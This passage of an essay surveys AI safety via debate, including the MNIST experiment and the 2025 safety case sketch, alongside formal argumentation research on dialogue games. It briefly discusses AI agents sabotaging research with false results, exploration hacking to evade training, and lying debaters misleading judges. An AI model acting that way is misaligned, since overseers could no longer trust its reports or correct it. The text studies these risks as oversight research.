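# AI Safety via Debate and Computational Argumentation

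## What AI debate is and what computational argumentation studies

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Computational argumentation is an older branch of AI. Its researchers write arguments in a form a computer can process, work out which arguments survive objections, and design rules for people or machines that argue with one another. The two come from different communities and began with different aims, but both study what happens when one party tries to refute another.

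### The supervision problem

Developers train AI systems partly by having people compare outputs and pushing the system towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods that let a weaker supervisor judge or train AI systems whose work it cannot check unaided, and researchers also use the term for the problem itself. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does not understand the science cannot give feedback that makes the report more accurate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds the condition that the overseer has substantially fewer resources than the system it oversees, so it cannot simply redo the work.

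Irving and colleagues ranked tasks by how hard they are to supervise. In the easiest cases, a person can demonstrate the behaviour for the system to copy. In harder cases, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise when it is done correctly, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. In still harder cases, the system's answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point them out, but its criticisms might also be wrong in ways the person cannot see, so they would need criticising too. They propose continuing this exchange as a debate, in which the two systems attack each other's points until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for the judge to settle.

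### The 2018 proposal

The basic game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one side's win is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning.

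The judge's instructions could be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters learn by self-play, as the program AlphaZero learned Go and chess. A system plays against copies of itself, and each improvement on one side makes the task harder for the other. After training, the developer can use the opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

The scheme depends on one claim, which the three authors stated as "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, they hoped, honesty is the best strategy, meaning that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only its own) both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hoped that ordinary training could find such an equilibrium and stay near it, and that the resulting debaters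 would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. They did not prove any of this for people, and they wrote that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a given setting is an empirical question.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure about Bali before anyone mentioned passports. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

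A debate follows a single line of argument through a huge tree of possible points and replies. The full justification for the right answer may be the whole tree, which is too large for anyone to read. The hope is that one line is good evidence about the rest when two strong opponents choose it, each looking ahead for the other's weak spots. Irving and colleagues compared this to Go, where a novice who could never evaluate the moves can still count the score at the end of a game between masters. They also drew an analogy to complexity theory, where a judge limited to quick computations can settle far harder questions by refereeing perfect debaters than by only checking answers.

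### The MNIST experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a useful argument, so "AI Safety via Debate" tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a small neural network, saw nothing at first. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, six in total in one version and four in the other. Neither could fake a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits the revealed pixels supported more strongly, and the debater arguing for that digit won.

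The authors had trained the judge beforehand to read digits from a few pixels chosen at random, and they kept it fixed during the debates. They ran the game in two forms. In one, the liar had to name its false digit at the start and stick to it. In the other, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit at all. These were the results, with the debate figures averaged over which side moved first:

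| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to shift | Honest wins, liar bound to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The right-hand column has the well-known figures, but the column before it is a fairer comparison with the judge alone, because the judge still chooses among all ten digits. When the liar is bound to one digit, the judge chooses between only two. Playing a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and crediting the liar if any of them worked, offset some of that advantage. Even so, much of the gain came from binding the liar to one digit. Turn order also mattered. With four pixels and an unbound liar, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when it moved first, hardly better than the result with random pixels.

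This is weak evidence for the proposal. The debaters did not learn anything. A search program with full access to the judge chose their pixels by trying 10,000 continuations per move. No people took part. The debaters' advantage was that they could see the picture, which stood in for the advantage that matters, being better at thinking. The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels with ink on them. Without that rule, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by revealing a blank spot where the stroke should have been.

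The authors also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters talked freely and could each reveal one pixel. In informal play, the authors found it extremely difficult to lie against an opponent who knew the game. They left formal tests to later work.

### AI debate in 2025 and 2026

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent account of what debate would have to achieve. Its four authors, including Irving, all had posts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the paper's setting, an AI company uses an agent for its own AI research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in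 an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

A developer who wanted to rely on debate in this setting would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When the debaters play that well, the system gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
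3. The error rate stays below a set limit while the system is in use, because debate training continues throughout.
4. That rate of error cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Nobody can yet rule out exploration hacking, which is a problem for the first claim. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never rewards them. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting it but no robust method, which they call a major gap.

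The second claim has to be defended indirectly, because a developer who could check the answers directly would not need debate. The authors imagine a process, too long to run in practice, that follows every argument and counterargument to the end and asks a (simulated) human judge about each. They suppose that this process would mostly reach the truth, and then ask whether debate gives the same results with practical resources. It might not if an argument is obfuscated, meaning that it is split into so many steps that neither debater can find its flaw, or if the judges are biased. The authors expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

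The case depends heavily on the fourth claim. It tolerates a small share of errors because a few errors cannot do much damage in an offline datacentre. The third claim depends on the same assumption, since retraining can only correct mistakes that the company survives. Where a single wrong action could be disastrous, the argument would need guarantees that it does not have. The authors do not think anybody can build a strong safety case on the sketch yet.

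Theorists have since worked mainly on the second claim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a new protocol with stronger guarantees than the one Buhl and colleagues had in mind, but only for the same class of problems, those whose answers do not change when small probabilities along the way shift a little. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions the framework behind such proofs, on the grounds that even a superhuman AI probably won't solve the worst cases of the hardest computational problems, and calls for a theory built around what systems can learn. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* raises a less mathematical objection, that a debater can establish a true claim and still frame the evidence to steer how the judge interprets it. On the empirical side, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the result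 in its title, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace human judges with cheap models.

Irving now works at Resolution, a research organisation he co-founded to study the alignment of superintelligent AI. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described scalable oversight as a model supervising itself as it grows stronger, and said that the large AI companies all count on some version of it. This differs considerably from the 2018 proposal, in which a person judges a debate between two machines. He also said that no method in use definitely works at scale, and that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial back-and-forth, so experiments on them reveal little about systems that could argue for hours.

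Irving is still more hopeful than some. In August 2026 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about AI, for ninety minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Scalable oversight was one of the main subjects. The LessWrong user gustaf published the exchange in *Transcript* (2026). Yudkowsky began by saying that current human institutions are more or less incapable of aligning superhuman AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

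### Computational argumentation

Computational argumentation, the older field, draws on two sources, the first of which is the philosophy of argument. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Stephen Toulmin held that formal logic is a poor model of how people justify claims in practice, and he looked to the law court instead. In his scheme, a claim rests on data, a warrant justifies the step from data to claim, and a rebuttal specifies when that step fails. Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) shifted attention from single arguments to exchanges between people. Hamblin treated dialogues as games with rules and gave each participant a commitment store, a public record of what they have asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. The ban on Alice's switch to Hawaii is an informal rule of this kind.

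The other source is non-monotonic reasoning, a branch of logic in AI that took shape around 1980. In classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, but in everyday reasoning it can. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, then withdraws that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Raymond Reiter published one of the first formal systems for such reasoning, default logic, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1980. In a 1987 paper in *Cognitive Science*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways to defeat an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from the reason to the conclusion. For example, if a wall looks red but a red lamp is shining on it, its appearance no longer supports the conclusion that it is red, though the lamp is no reason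 to think the wall is some other color.

Phan Minh Dung introduced the field's common model, the argumentation framework, in a 1995 paper, also in *Artificial Intelligence*. A framework consists only of a set of arguments and a relation specifying which arguments attack which, without representing the arguments' internal structure. In the holiday debate, the point about expedited service attacks the passport objection, which attacks the case for Bali. Nothing attacks the point about expedited service, so it is accepted. It defeats the passport objection, so the case for Bali is accepted too. Dung showed that several existing non-monotonic logics were special cases of his model, which helps explain why so much later work builds on it.

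Research on dialogue games goes back to Hamblin. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), sorted dialogues by how they start and what they are for. A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinion, and each side tries to win the other over. In an inquiry dialogue, the participants pool what they know to settle an open question. AI researchers turned such models into protocols for software agents, and a workshop series on argumentation in multi-agent systems began in 2004. AI debate does not quite match either type, because the debaters act as if in a persuasion dialogue but don't care about convincing each other, while the person who set up the debate wants the result of an inquiry.

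Persuasion systems choose arguments based on what a particular person believes and cares about, often to encourage healthier behaviour. Anthony Hunter set out a research programme for them in the journal *Argument & Computation* in 2018. Argument mining aims to identify claims, premises, and the links between them in ordinary text. Legal documents were an early testing ground, and the first workshop on the subject was held in Baltimore in 2014, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The best-known system to use argument mining is IBM's Project Debater, which argued against human debaters in public in 2018, the year of the OpenAI proposal. Noam Slonim and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2021. Its purpose was to persuade an audience, not to supervise other AI systems.

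The field's main conference, Computational Models of Argument, first met in Liverpool in 2006, and *Argument & Computation* began publication in 2010.

### The parts of a debate protocol

The designer of a debate between AI systems has to settle five things, either by setting explicit rules or by leaving them to training or the judge's common sense. The 2018 proposal sets rules for some and leaves others to training or the judge.

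- Permitted moves. Irving and colleagues let debaters make any short statement. If the question comes with more material than a judge could read, debaters may reveal pieces of it, and the scheme works only if they cannot forge the pieces.
- The evaluation of arguments. One successful refutation is enough to win, even against an opponent who made several other good points. Human competitive debating works differently, since there a team loses credit for every point it leaves unanswered. The authors expected that judges might find their rule unnatural, and they saw trouble with conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence together.
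- The debaters' incentives. Only winning pays. In the intended game, unlike the MNIST test, nobody has to lie, because each debater picks its own answer. A debater can also win by admitting ignorance, provided it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified.
- Length. The limit on statements is fixed, and some questions need more steps than it allows. A debater may then claim that the question cannot be settled within the limit, and the opponent can refute the claim by settling it.
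- The judge. Human time is expensive, so a model that predicts human verdicts would decide most debates. The authors worried about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They reasoned that above some threshold of judging ability only the debaters' own capacity limits what debate can do, and they did not know whether people are above it.

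## Did debate researchers ignore argumentation research?

Argumentation researchers had worked on several of these design questions for about twenty years before Irving and colleagues wrote their proposal. *Alignment Gaps*, a LessWrong post by an Ericsson employee, complains that the proposal never mentions them. It argues that papers on AI alignment often overlook peer-reviewed research on closely related problems that goes by other names. It says that research on the inner workings of neural networks neglects formal verification, and that work on human values neglects the theory of voting and collective choice. But it praises a preprint on cooperation between AI systems for reviewing related fields well, including automated argumentation.

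### Credit and usefulness

The post's author makes two complaints about AI debate. The first is that the 2018 paper fails to credit some two decades of research on argumentative dialogue, either because its authors did not know of it or because they chose to leave it out. "Two decades" is about right, since the papers the post links to date from 1997 onwards. The second complaint is that this research should "undoubtedly" inform any work on agents that exchange statements before a judge. The two complaints need different evidence, because a paper can omit research that would not have helped it or credit research without using it.

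Argumentation research may be useful to debate researchers because formal dialogue games define things that the 2018 proposal leaves loose. A claim may be a formula in some logic or a sentence in ordinary language. A move may be an assertion, a challenge, an inquiry or a concession. The protocol determines who may move next and which replies are legal. The outcome could be, for example, the set of claims that all participants accept at the end. Researchers have also studied which strategies lead to which outcomes, including outcomes where the accepted claims are true. The author calls the 2018 proposal vague and informal by comparison.

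The author calls the exercise an informed guess from someone who leans towards argumentation and knows less about machine learning. The author argues only that the older research is relevant, and declines to explain in detail how it would solve any alignment problem. The claim that the research is useful is therefore much less developed than the claim about credit.

One commenter objected that the post sometimes sounds like asking why a paper on human psychology doesn't cite a paper on mouse psychology. Psychologists should know that research on mice exists, the commenter wrote, but not every paper needs a paragraph about it. The commenter thought papers on human preferences were a harder case, because that work is closer to engineering and the question is which earlier attempts a new one should be compared with.

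The author answered that nobody has to cite everything relevant, but researchers should do a quick keyword search. If they find something close, they can mention it so that readers can follow it up, argue that it does not apply, or try to use it and show where it fails, which might prompt its supporters to improve it. The author added that citation counts are "only the metrics game" and that the purpose of citing is to let other people relate the new work to what they already know.

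The author has the stronger argument on AI debate. The objector's example was that a paper on interpreting deep neural networks need not discuss decision trees, which are a different kind of model. But formal dialogue games are much closer to AI debate than decision trees are to neural networks, since in both, two parties take turns making claims under rules until one wins. The objector also did not defend the 2018 paper, and thanked the author for pointing out argumentation games, having never heard of them.

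### What the bibliographies show

The charge about credit is easy to test. Five researchers account for a good part of the argumentation literature that bears on debate. The previous section described the work of three of them, Phan Minh Dung, Douglas Walton and Anthony Hunter. The other two are Henry Prakken, who surveyed formal systems for persuasion dialogue in 2006, and Iyad Rahwan, who has studied argument between self-interested agents.

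The 2018 paper has 33 references, and none is to any of the five. Several concern Go and other games. Seven, from the psychology of reasoning, deal with how prior beliefs distort people's judgement of arguments. The source on how competitive debaters behave is an episode of the radio programme *Radiolab*. The authors call legal argument a useful analogy and write that a better understanding of when it reaches the truth would inform the design of debates, but they cite no research on legal argument.

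A year later, Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, did what the Ericsson author asks for. Both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kovařík also worked at the Czech Technical University. Their review of related work has a paragraph on argumentation, where they recommend Prakken's survey as particularly suitable for their purposes. They set Dung's frameworks aside, mainly because these focus on claims that can be retracted and take the structure of the arguments as given. This corresponds to two of the Ericsson author's three options, and the paper came out years before the post.

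Later theorists did not follow them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looked for debate rules under which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing. Their main example is an AI that drafts a law or a contract, and they cite two news stories about expensive misplaced commas to show what is at stake. The paper cites none of the five researchers, and neither does *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Of the first seven references in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), four are on AI debate and three are on complexity theory.

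| Paper | Year | Cites, of the five | Relatives it does cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | 2018 | None | Complexity theory, game-playing programs, psychology of belief |
| Kovařík and Carey | 2019 | Dung, Prakken | Game theory, alignment forum posts |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | 2023 | None | Interactive proofs, training with human feedback |
| *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* | 2026 | None | Interactive proofs, query complexity |

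Checking for only five names is a crude test, but the three papers with "None" in the table do not cite other argumentation researchers either. The sample is a bigger problem, because it has only four papers and they are not independent. Irving is an author of two, and so is Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind. The table therefore covers one small group of theorists, plus Kovařík and Carey. It includes none of the experiments in which language models debate each other, and the people who run those may read more widely.

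Some argumentation researchers do know about AI debate. The Ericsson author points to two attempts to formalise it with tools from argumentation. One is a model of moral debate based on abstract argumentation, the approach that Dung began. The author also mentions work that combines argumentation with training from human feedback, in the hope of a better reward model (the part of the training system that predicts human preferences). These few examples don't show how widely argumentation researchers have taken up AI debate.

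### Why the gap appeared

The origin of debate explains much of this. Irving and colleagues write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification, an earlier proposal by Christiano and others. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers into a full one. The system then learns to produce such full answers directly, which lets the person tackle harder questions in the next round.

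Complexity theory linked amplification and debate. The class PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It can be defined by recursion, where a problem repeatedly breaks into subproblems, which resembles amplification, or by games between two opponents, which resemble debate. Someone who arrives at debate this way already has a theory of two-sided argument and may not look for another.

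Later theorists kept the same approach, partly for a technical reason. Classical results on interactive proofs show that a weak checker can verify the work of a single very powerful prover, but they require a precise definition of what counts as correct. In AI oversight the standard is human judgement, which researchers can consult but cannot write down as code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the classical theorems are false when the computation may consult a black box of this kind, and that making two provers compete avoids this problem. The opponent in these papers therefore serves a mathematical purpose that has little to do with how people argue with one another.

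According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, scalable oversight researchers mostly assume that an AI system is stronger than its overseer because it can compute more. If so, the natural question is how much computation and how many human judgements a protocol needs, which complexity theorists have the tools to answer.

The 2018 paper also gave little credit to earlier work in general. In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian had already studied two competing provers who try to convince a limited verifier, which is close to the formal core of AI debate. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's 1981 work on alternating Turing machines is even closer to the PSPACE argument. The 2018 paper cites neither and relies on a textbook for its complexity theory. These omissions make a deliberate snub of argumentation research look unlikely. Theorists later added the missing complexity references. Brown-Cohen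 and colleagues discuss Feige and Kilian, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* credits both earlier works. Nobody in this circle did the same for argumentation, and by 2026 the haste of a first proposal is a less plausible explanation.

The founders were also interested in other disciplines. In 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, published "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" in the online journal *Distill*. They argued that training AI to do what people want depends on open questions about human rationality, emotion and bias, which only experiments on people can settle. Since language models were still too weak to debate, they suggested that people play the debaters as well as the judge. They wanted collaborators who could run careful experiments, so a logician who designs dialogue protocols might well have thought the article was meant for others.

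The two communities also publish in different places. The Ericsson author tells alignment researchers to read the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and conferences such as IJCAI and AAMAS. Debate researchers have published important results in forum posts, including the first account of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Christiano posted on the Alignment Forum in 2020. A second commenter on *Alignment Gaps* felt that much of AI safety either deliberately isolates itself from academia or doesn't want to engage with it, and suspected that academics distrust AI safety in return.

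Separate publication venues probably contribute to the gap between the two fields, and I don't expect peer review alone to close it. The doubly-efficient debate paper appeared in 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where a reviewer is more likely to ask for a missing baseline than for a survey of persuasion dialogue.

### Would the research have helped?

The best evidence on whether the older work is useful comes from Kovařík and Carey, who had read some of it and could choose what to take. They model the 2018 game mathematically. Both debaters know the true state of the world, and the judge may run one experiment, such as checking a single pixel, before dividing the reward. The designer controls the legal answers, the language of the debate, the protocol for which arguments may follow which, the stopping condition, the choice of experiment and the payoffs. A debate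 is "truth-promoting" if optimal play always ends in a correct answer.

This list is very close to the one in *Alignment Gaps*, which mentions a mathematical framework inspired by argumentation protocols and may well be referring to this paper. However, this paper's results come from game theory and probability. Most of them concern a simple version of the game in which debaters reveal one true fact per turn and the judge updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

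One result gives a way to spot a bad debate without knowing the right answer. Suppose the question asks for a number between 0 and 1. With optimal play, the judge's final estimate can depend on which side speaks last. Call the lower possible estimate L and the higher one H. Any answer from L to H is then an optimal opening for a debater, so in the worst case the debate ends at L or H, whichever is further from the truth, and the error is at least (H − L)/2. Kovařík and Carey draw the practical rule that if swapping the order of speakers changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

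The MNIST experiment shows how the rule might work. With four pixels, moving second instead of first raised the honest debater's win rate from 51.0% to 68.4% against an unbound liar, but only from 83.8% to 86.7% against a liar bound to one digit. The comparison is confounded because binding also made the judge's choice easier. Still, Irving and colleagues say that holding the liar to its claim is crucial in this experiment.

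The OpenAI researchers had independently arrived at a simple version of Hamblin's commitment store. That supports the complaint that debate researchers reinvented existing work, though this simple version took them little effort. A fuller version may be harder to improvise. Kovařík and Carey think that high-level claims, and the commitments they create, are probably critical to the success of debate. A debater who says that a brown patch is a dog's ear, for example, has to keep every later statement consistent with that. To handle such cases, they propose borrowing "effect rules" from Prakken, which specify how each new argument changes what the debaters are committed to. These rules are the part of argumentation research they most wanted to use, but Kovařík and Carey leave them to future work, and none of their theorems depends on them.

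The ten worries about debate that Irving and colleagues listed in 2018 also indicate where argumentation research could help. About half concern training, security or computation. For example, two debaters might both learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they never meet any. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while. A better dialogue protocol would not obviously prevent that cycle.

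The other worries are about arguments and the people who hear them. They include belief bias, the handling of many weak pieces of evidence, and the possibility that each new statement swings the judge's opinion, right up to the last one. The Ericsson author's claim is much more plausible for these worries, and debate researchers have begun to reach similar questions on their own. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* criticises earlier oversight research for concentrating on what an overseer can verify with limited computation and neglecting the effects of framing. Hunter's research programme on persuasion systems deals with a closely related problem from the persuader's side.

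## Rules for what may be said

The rules of a dialogue game depend on what the dialogue is for. Besides persuasion and inquiry, Walton and Krabbe distinguished four types: negotiation settles a conflict of interest, deliberation leads to a decision on what to do, information seeking passes knowledge from one party to another, and a quarrel substitutes for a fight. Hamblin's commitment stores can record the parties' commitments in any of them.

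Of the dialogue types, persuasion has the rules closest to those of AI debate. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, points out that a two-person persuasion dialogue is a zero-sum game, because at most one side gives up its position. He suggests that this may be the main difference between persuasion and dialogue types such as inquiry. AI debate is also zero-sum.

Commitments are public positions, and they may differ from beliefs. A defendant who knows he is guilty but pleads not guilty is committed to his innocence. This makes commitments convenient for AI debate, since a judge has access to the transcript but not to a debater's beliefs.

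### The parts of a persuasion dialogue

Prakken describes the games in his survey with one set of elements:

- The topic language is a logical language for stating facts, such as "the car is safe".
- The communication language contains the things a speaker can do with those statements. The main ones are to claim something, ask why, argue for it, concede it and retract it.
- The protocol is a function that takes the dialogue so far and returns the set of legal next moves. Turn-taking and termination rules are part of it.
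- Effect rules determine how each move changes the commitment stores.
- Outcome rules determine who wins.

A game may also have a context, a body of knowledge that nobody may dispute, such as the relevant statutes in a lawsuit.

Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, builds a family of protocols from these parts. Every move after the first must reply to a particular earlier move by the other side, and it must either attack that move or surrender to it:

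| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim something | Ask why | Concede it |
| Ask why | Argue for it | Retract it |
| Argue for it | Ask why about a premise, or give a counterargument | Concede a premise or the conclusion |
| Concede or retract | None | None |

A player who claims or concedes a statement adds it to their store, and retracting the statement removes it. Giving an argument adds its premises and conclusion. Challenging a statement by asking why adds nothing. Players may not reply to their own moves or take back a surrender, and a player who returns to an earlier move must give a new reply.

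The table does not allow a new claim after the opening. Alice's switch to Hawaii in the holiday debate would therefore be an illegal move, and no judge would have to decide how much to count it against her.

### A worked example

Prakken's running example is an argument between Paul and Olga about Paul's car. The last column shows who is ahead after each move.

| Move | Paul's store | Olga's store | Ahead |
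|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paul claims that his car is safe | safe | empty | Paul |
| 2. Olga asks why | safe | empty | Olga |
| 3. Paul argues that it is safe since it has an airbag | safe; airbag | empty | Paul |
| 4. Olga concedes the airbag | safe; airbag | airbag | Paul |
| 5. Olga argues that the car is not safe, since newspapers report airbags going off without cause | safe; airbag | airbag; reports; not safe | Olga |
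| 6. Paul concedes that newspapers report this | safe; airbag; reports | airbag; reports; not safe | Olga |
| 7. Paul argues that the reports prove nothing, since newspapers are unreliable about technology | safe; airbag; reports; newspapers unreliable; reports prove nothing | airbag; reports; not safe | Paul |
| 8. Olga argues that the car is not safe, since its top speed is very high | safe; airbag; reports; newspapers unreliable; reports prove nothing | airbag; reports; not safe; high speed | Olga |

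To find out who is ahead, start from the latest moves and work back. A move is "in" if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out". A move with no replies is therefore in. A move is out if at least one attack on it is in. Paul is ahead whenever his opening claim is in. (Conceding one premise, as Olga does at move 4, does not surrender the whole argument.)

At move 8 Olga goes back to Paul's airbag argument and attacks it in a second way. She never answers his point about newspapers and doesn't need to, because one successful attack on the airbag argument is enough. Paul now has to attack the new argument, give another reason why the car is safe, or retract his claim.

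The strictest protocol in the paper adds a relevance rule, under which an attack is legal only if it changes who is ahead. A concession is legal only where an attack would have changed who is ahead. The turn passes as soon as the speaker is ahead, so each turn consists of any number of concessions followed by one attack, as in moves 4 and 5. A looser version lets a player add a second winning line or remove one of the opponent's. It suits parliamentary debates, where speakers answer several points at once.

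This is a purely structural test. Prakken notes that "you owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" could pass it.

### Stopping, stalling and winning

Formally, a dialogue ends when the player whose turn it is has no legal move. Prakken expects this to be rare, because a player can nearly always find another argument or ask why about another premise. A stubborn player can therefore stall indefinitely. One remedy is to give the dialogue a context of undisputed facts. Another is to let a third party reverse the burden of proof, so that whoever challenges a premise has to argue against it. Prakken's *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (2008) also deals with disputes that have a neutral decision-maker.

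The older philosophical games need no referee because the participants' commitments decide the result. Paul loses when he retracts his claim, and Olga loses when she concedes it. Prakken calls this pure persuasion and contrasts it with conflict resolution, where somebody can lose without giving in, as when a court convicts a defendant who still maintains his innocence. AI debate is conflict resolution, since neither debater has to persuade the other.

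The running score in the last column cannot replace the judge, though. Under the strict protocol, a player who still has an attack available is always ahead at the end of their turn. AI debate stops after a fixed number of statements, so the last speaker would usually win by this score, whatever the merits of their arguments.

Prakken proves a stronger result for finite dialogues without surrenders. If the players have made every counterargument that the available premises allow, the proponent is ahead exactly when the premises that survived challenge justify the opening claim. Making every available counterargument is a demanding condition, similar to the assumption of near-optimal play in theories of AI debate. The theorem's conclusion is weaker than what AI debate needs, because it relates the result to the players' premises without establishing whether those premises are true. The theorem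 still holds if Paul and Olga share a false belief about airbags.

### How firmly commitments should bind

Argumentation researchers disagree about what should happen when a speaker's commitments conflict. One option in Prakken's paper is to require that every move leave the speaker's commitments consistent, and to bar speakers from challenging a statement that follows from their own commitments.

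J. D. Mackenzie's 1979 system, one of the first after Hamblin's, let participants contradict themselves. If someone's commitments conflict in an obvious way, though, an opponent can use a move called "resolve" to make them withdraw one. Silence counts as consent, so a claim enters the listener's commitment store as well as the speaker's and stays there until the listener challenges it.

Prakken also sketches a move that lets players argue from their opponent's commitments. If Paul asks Olga to justify a claim that follows from his own commitments, she can answer by deducing it from them. Paul must then retract one of the commitments she used or lose the point.

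Walton and Krabbe add a distinction between assertions and concessions. Both go on the record, but a speaker has to defend only assertions. The distinction would be useful in AI debate, where an honest debater may want to grant a minor point for the sake of argument without using its limited statements to prove it.

Retraction is the hardest part to get right. If retraction is free, a player in trouble can abandon one position after another and the dispute never ends. If it is too difficult, the better case can lose. Prakken gives an example of the second problem:

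1. A player supports a point with some reason.
2. The opponent asks why, and the player switches to a different reason without withdrawing the first.
3. Later the opponent builds an attack on the denial of the first reason.
4. The player has a winning reply, but it also relies on that denial.

The consistency rule forbids the reply because the first reason is still in the player's store. The relevance rule forbids withdrawing that reason because doing so would not change who is ahead. The player therefore has a winning argument but cannot make it. In an AI debate with such rules, a debater with the right answer could lose because of one careless early statement.

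How many of these rules a designer has to write down depends on the players. Prakken thought that people are often reasonable enough that much can be left to convention. He wrote in 2005 that software with programmed self-interest is different, because "such software agents will explore the entire space of possibilities to avoid losing". Self-play training makes AI debaters search in much the same way, so they may find loopholes that human debaters would ignore.

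### Rules about what a speaker believes

So far the rules have concerned only the public record. Simon Parsons, Michael Wooldridge and Leila Amgoud went further in a 2003 paper and regulated the link between what an agent says and what it believes. Each agent has a belief base, a set of formulas from which it builds arguments, and an attitude that determines what it may assert:

- A confident agent may assert anything it can build an argument for.
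- A careful agent may do so only if it cannot build a stronger counterargument.
- A thoughtful agent may do so only if its argument is acceptable once it has weighed all the arguments and counterarguments it can build.

Three matching attitudes, credulous, cautious and skeptical, govern what an agent accepts from others. Because agents must follow their attitudes, researchers can prove things about the results. Prakken reports that for one protocol in this line of work, if both agents end up committed to the topic, their combined beliefs support it. The researchers showed that this can fail for another protocol.

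Strict attitudes can also prevent agents from pooling what they know. Prakken gives an example in symbols, which a school closure can illustrate. One agent believes that it snowed and that snow closes the school. The other believes, on weaker grounds, that the school is open. Together their beliefs support the conclusion that it is closed. The first agent claims that the school is closed. The second, if it is cautious, has to claim that it is open, and when asked why, can only repeat that belief. A ban on repetition then ends the dialogue before the first agent can mention the snow.

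AI debate cannot borrow these rules directly. Requiring every debater to be thoughtful would come close to requiring honesty, and a developer who could enforce that would have little need for an opponent. The researchers in formal argumentation could check compliance because they had written the belief bases themselves, but nobody can check it by reading a transcript. Prakken describes a disagreement in his field about whether such attitudes belong in the protocol, and in his own framework the participants' beliefs do not affect which moves are legal. The 2018 proposal takes a similar approach, in the hope that honesty will emerge as the best way to win.

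### The 2019 debate game in the same terms

Kovařík and Carey's model of AI debate borrows much of this vocabulary. A debate game for a given question proceeds as follows:

1. The state of the world is drawn from a probability distribution and shown to both debaters.
2. The debaters choose their answers at the same time.
3. They take turns making arguments. The protocol determines which arguments are legal, given the question, the two answers and everything argued so far.
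4. When the dialogue reaches a terminal state, the judge carries out one experiment and learns something about the world.
5. Each debater receives a payoff between −1 and 1, and the two payoffs sum to zero.
6. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome, with ties broken at random.
7. The debate error is the distance between that outcome and the truth.

Most of the pieces have a counterpart in a persuasion dialogue:

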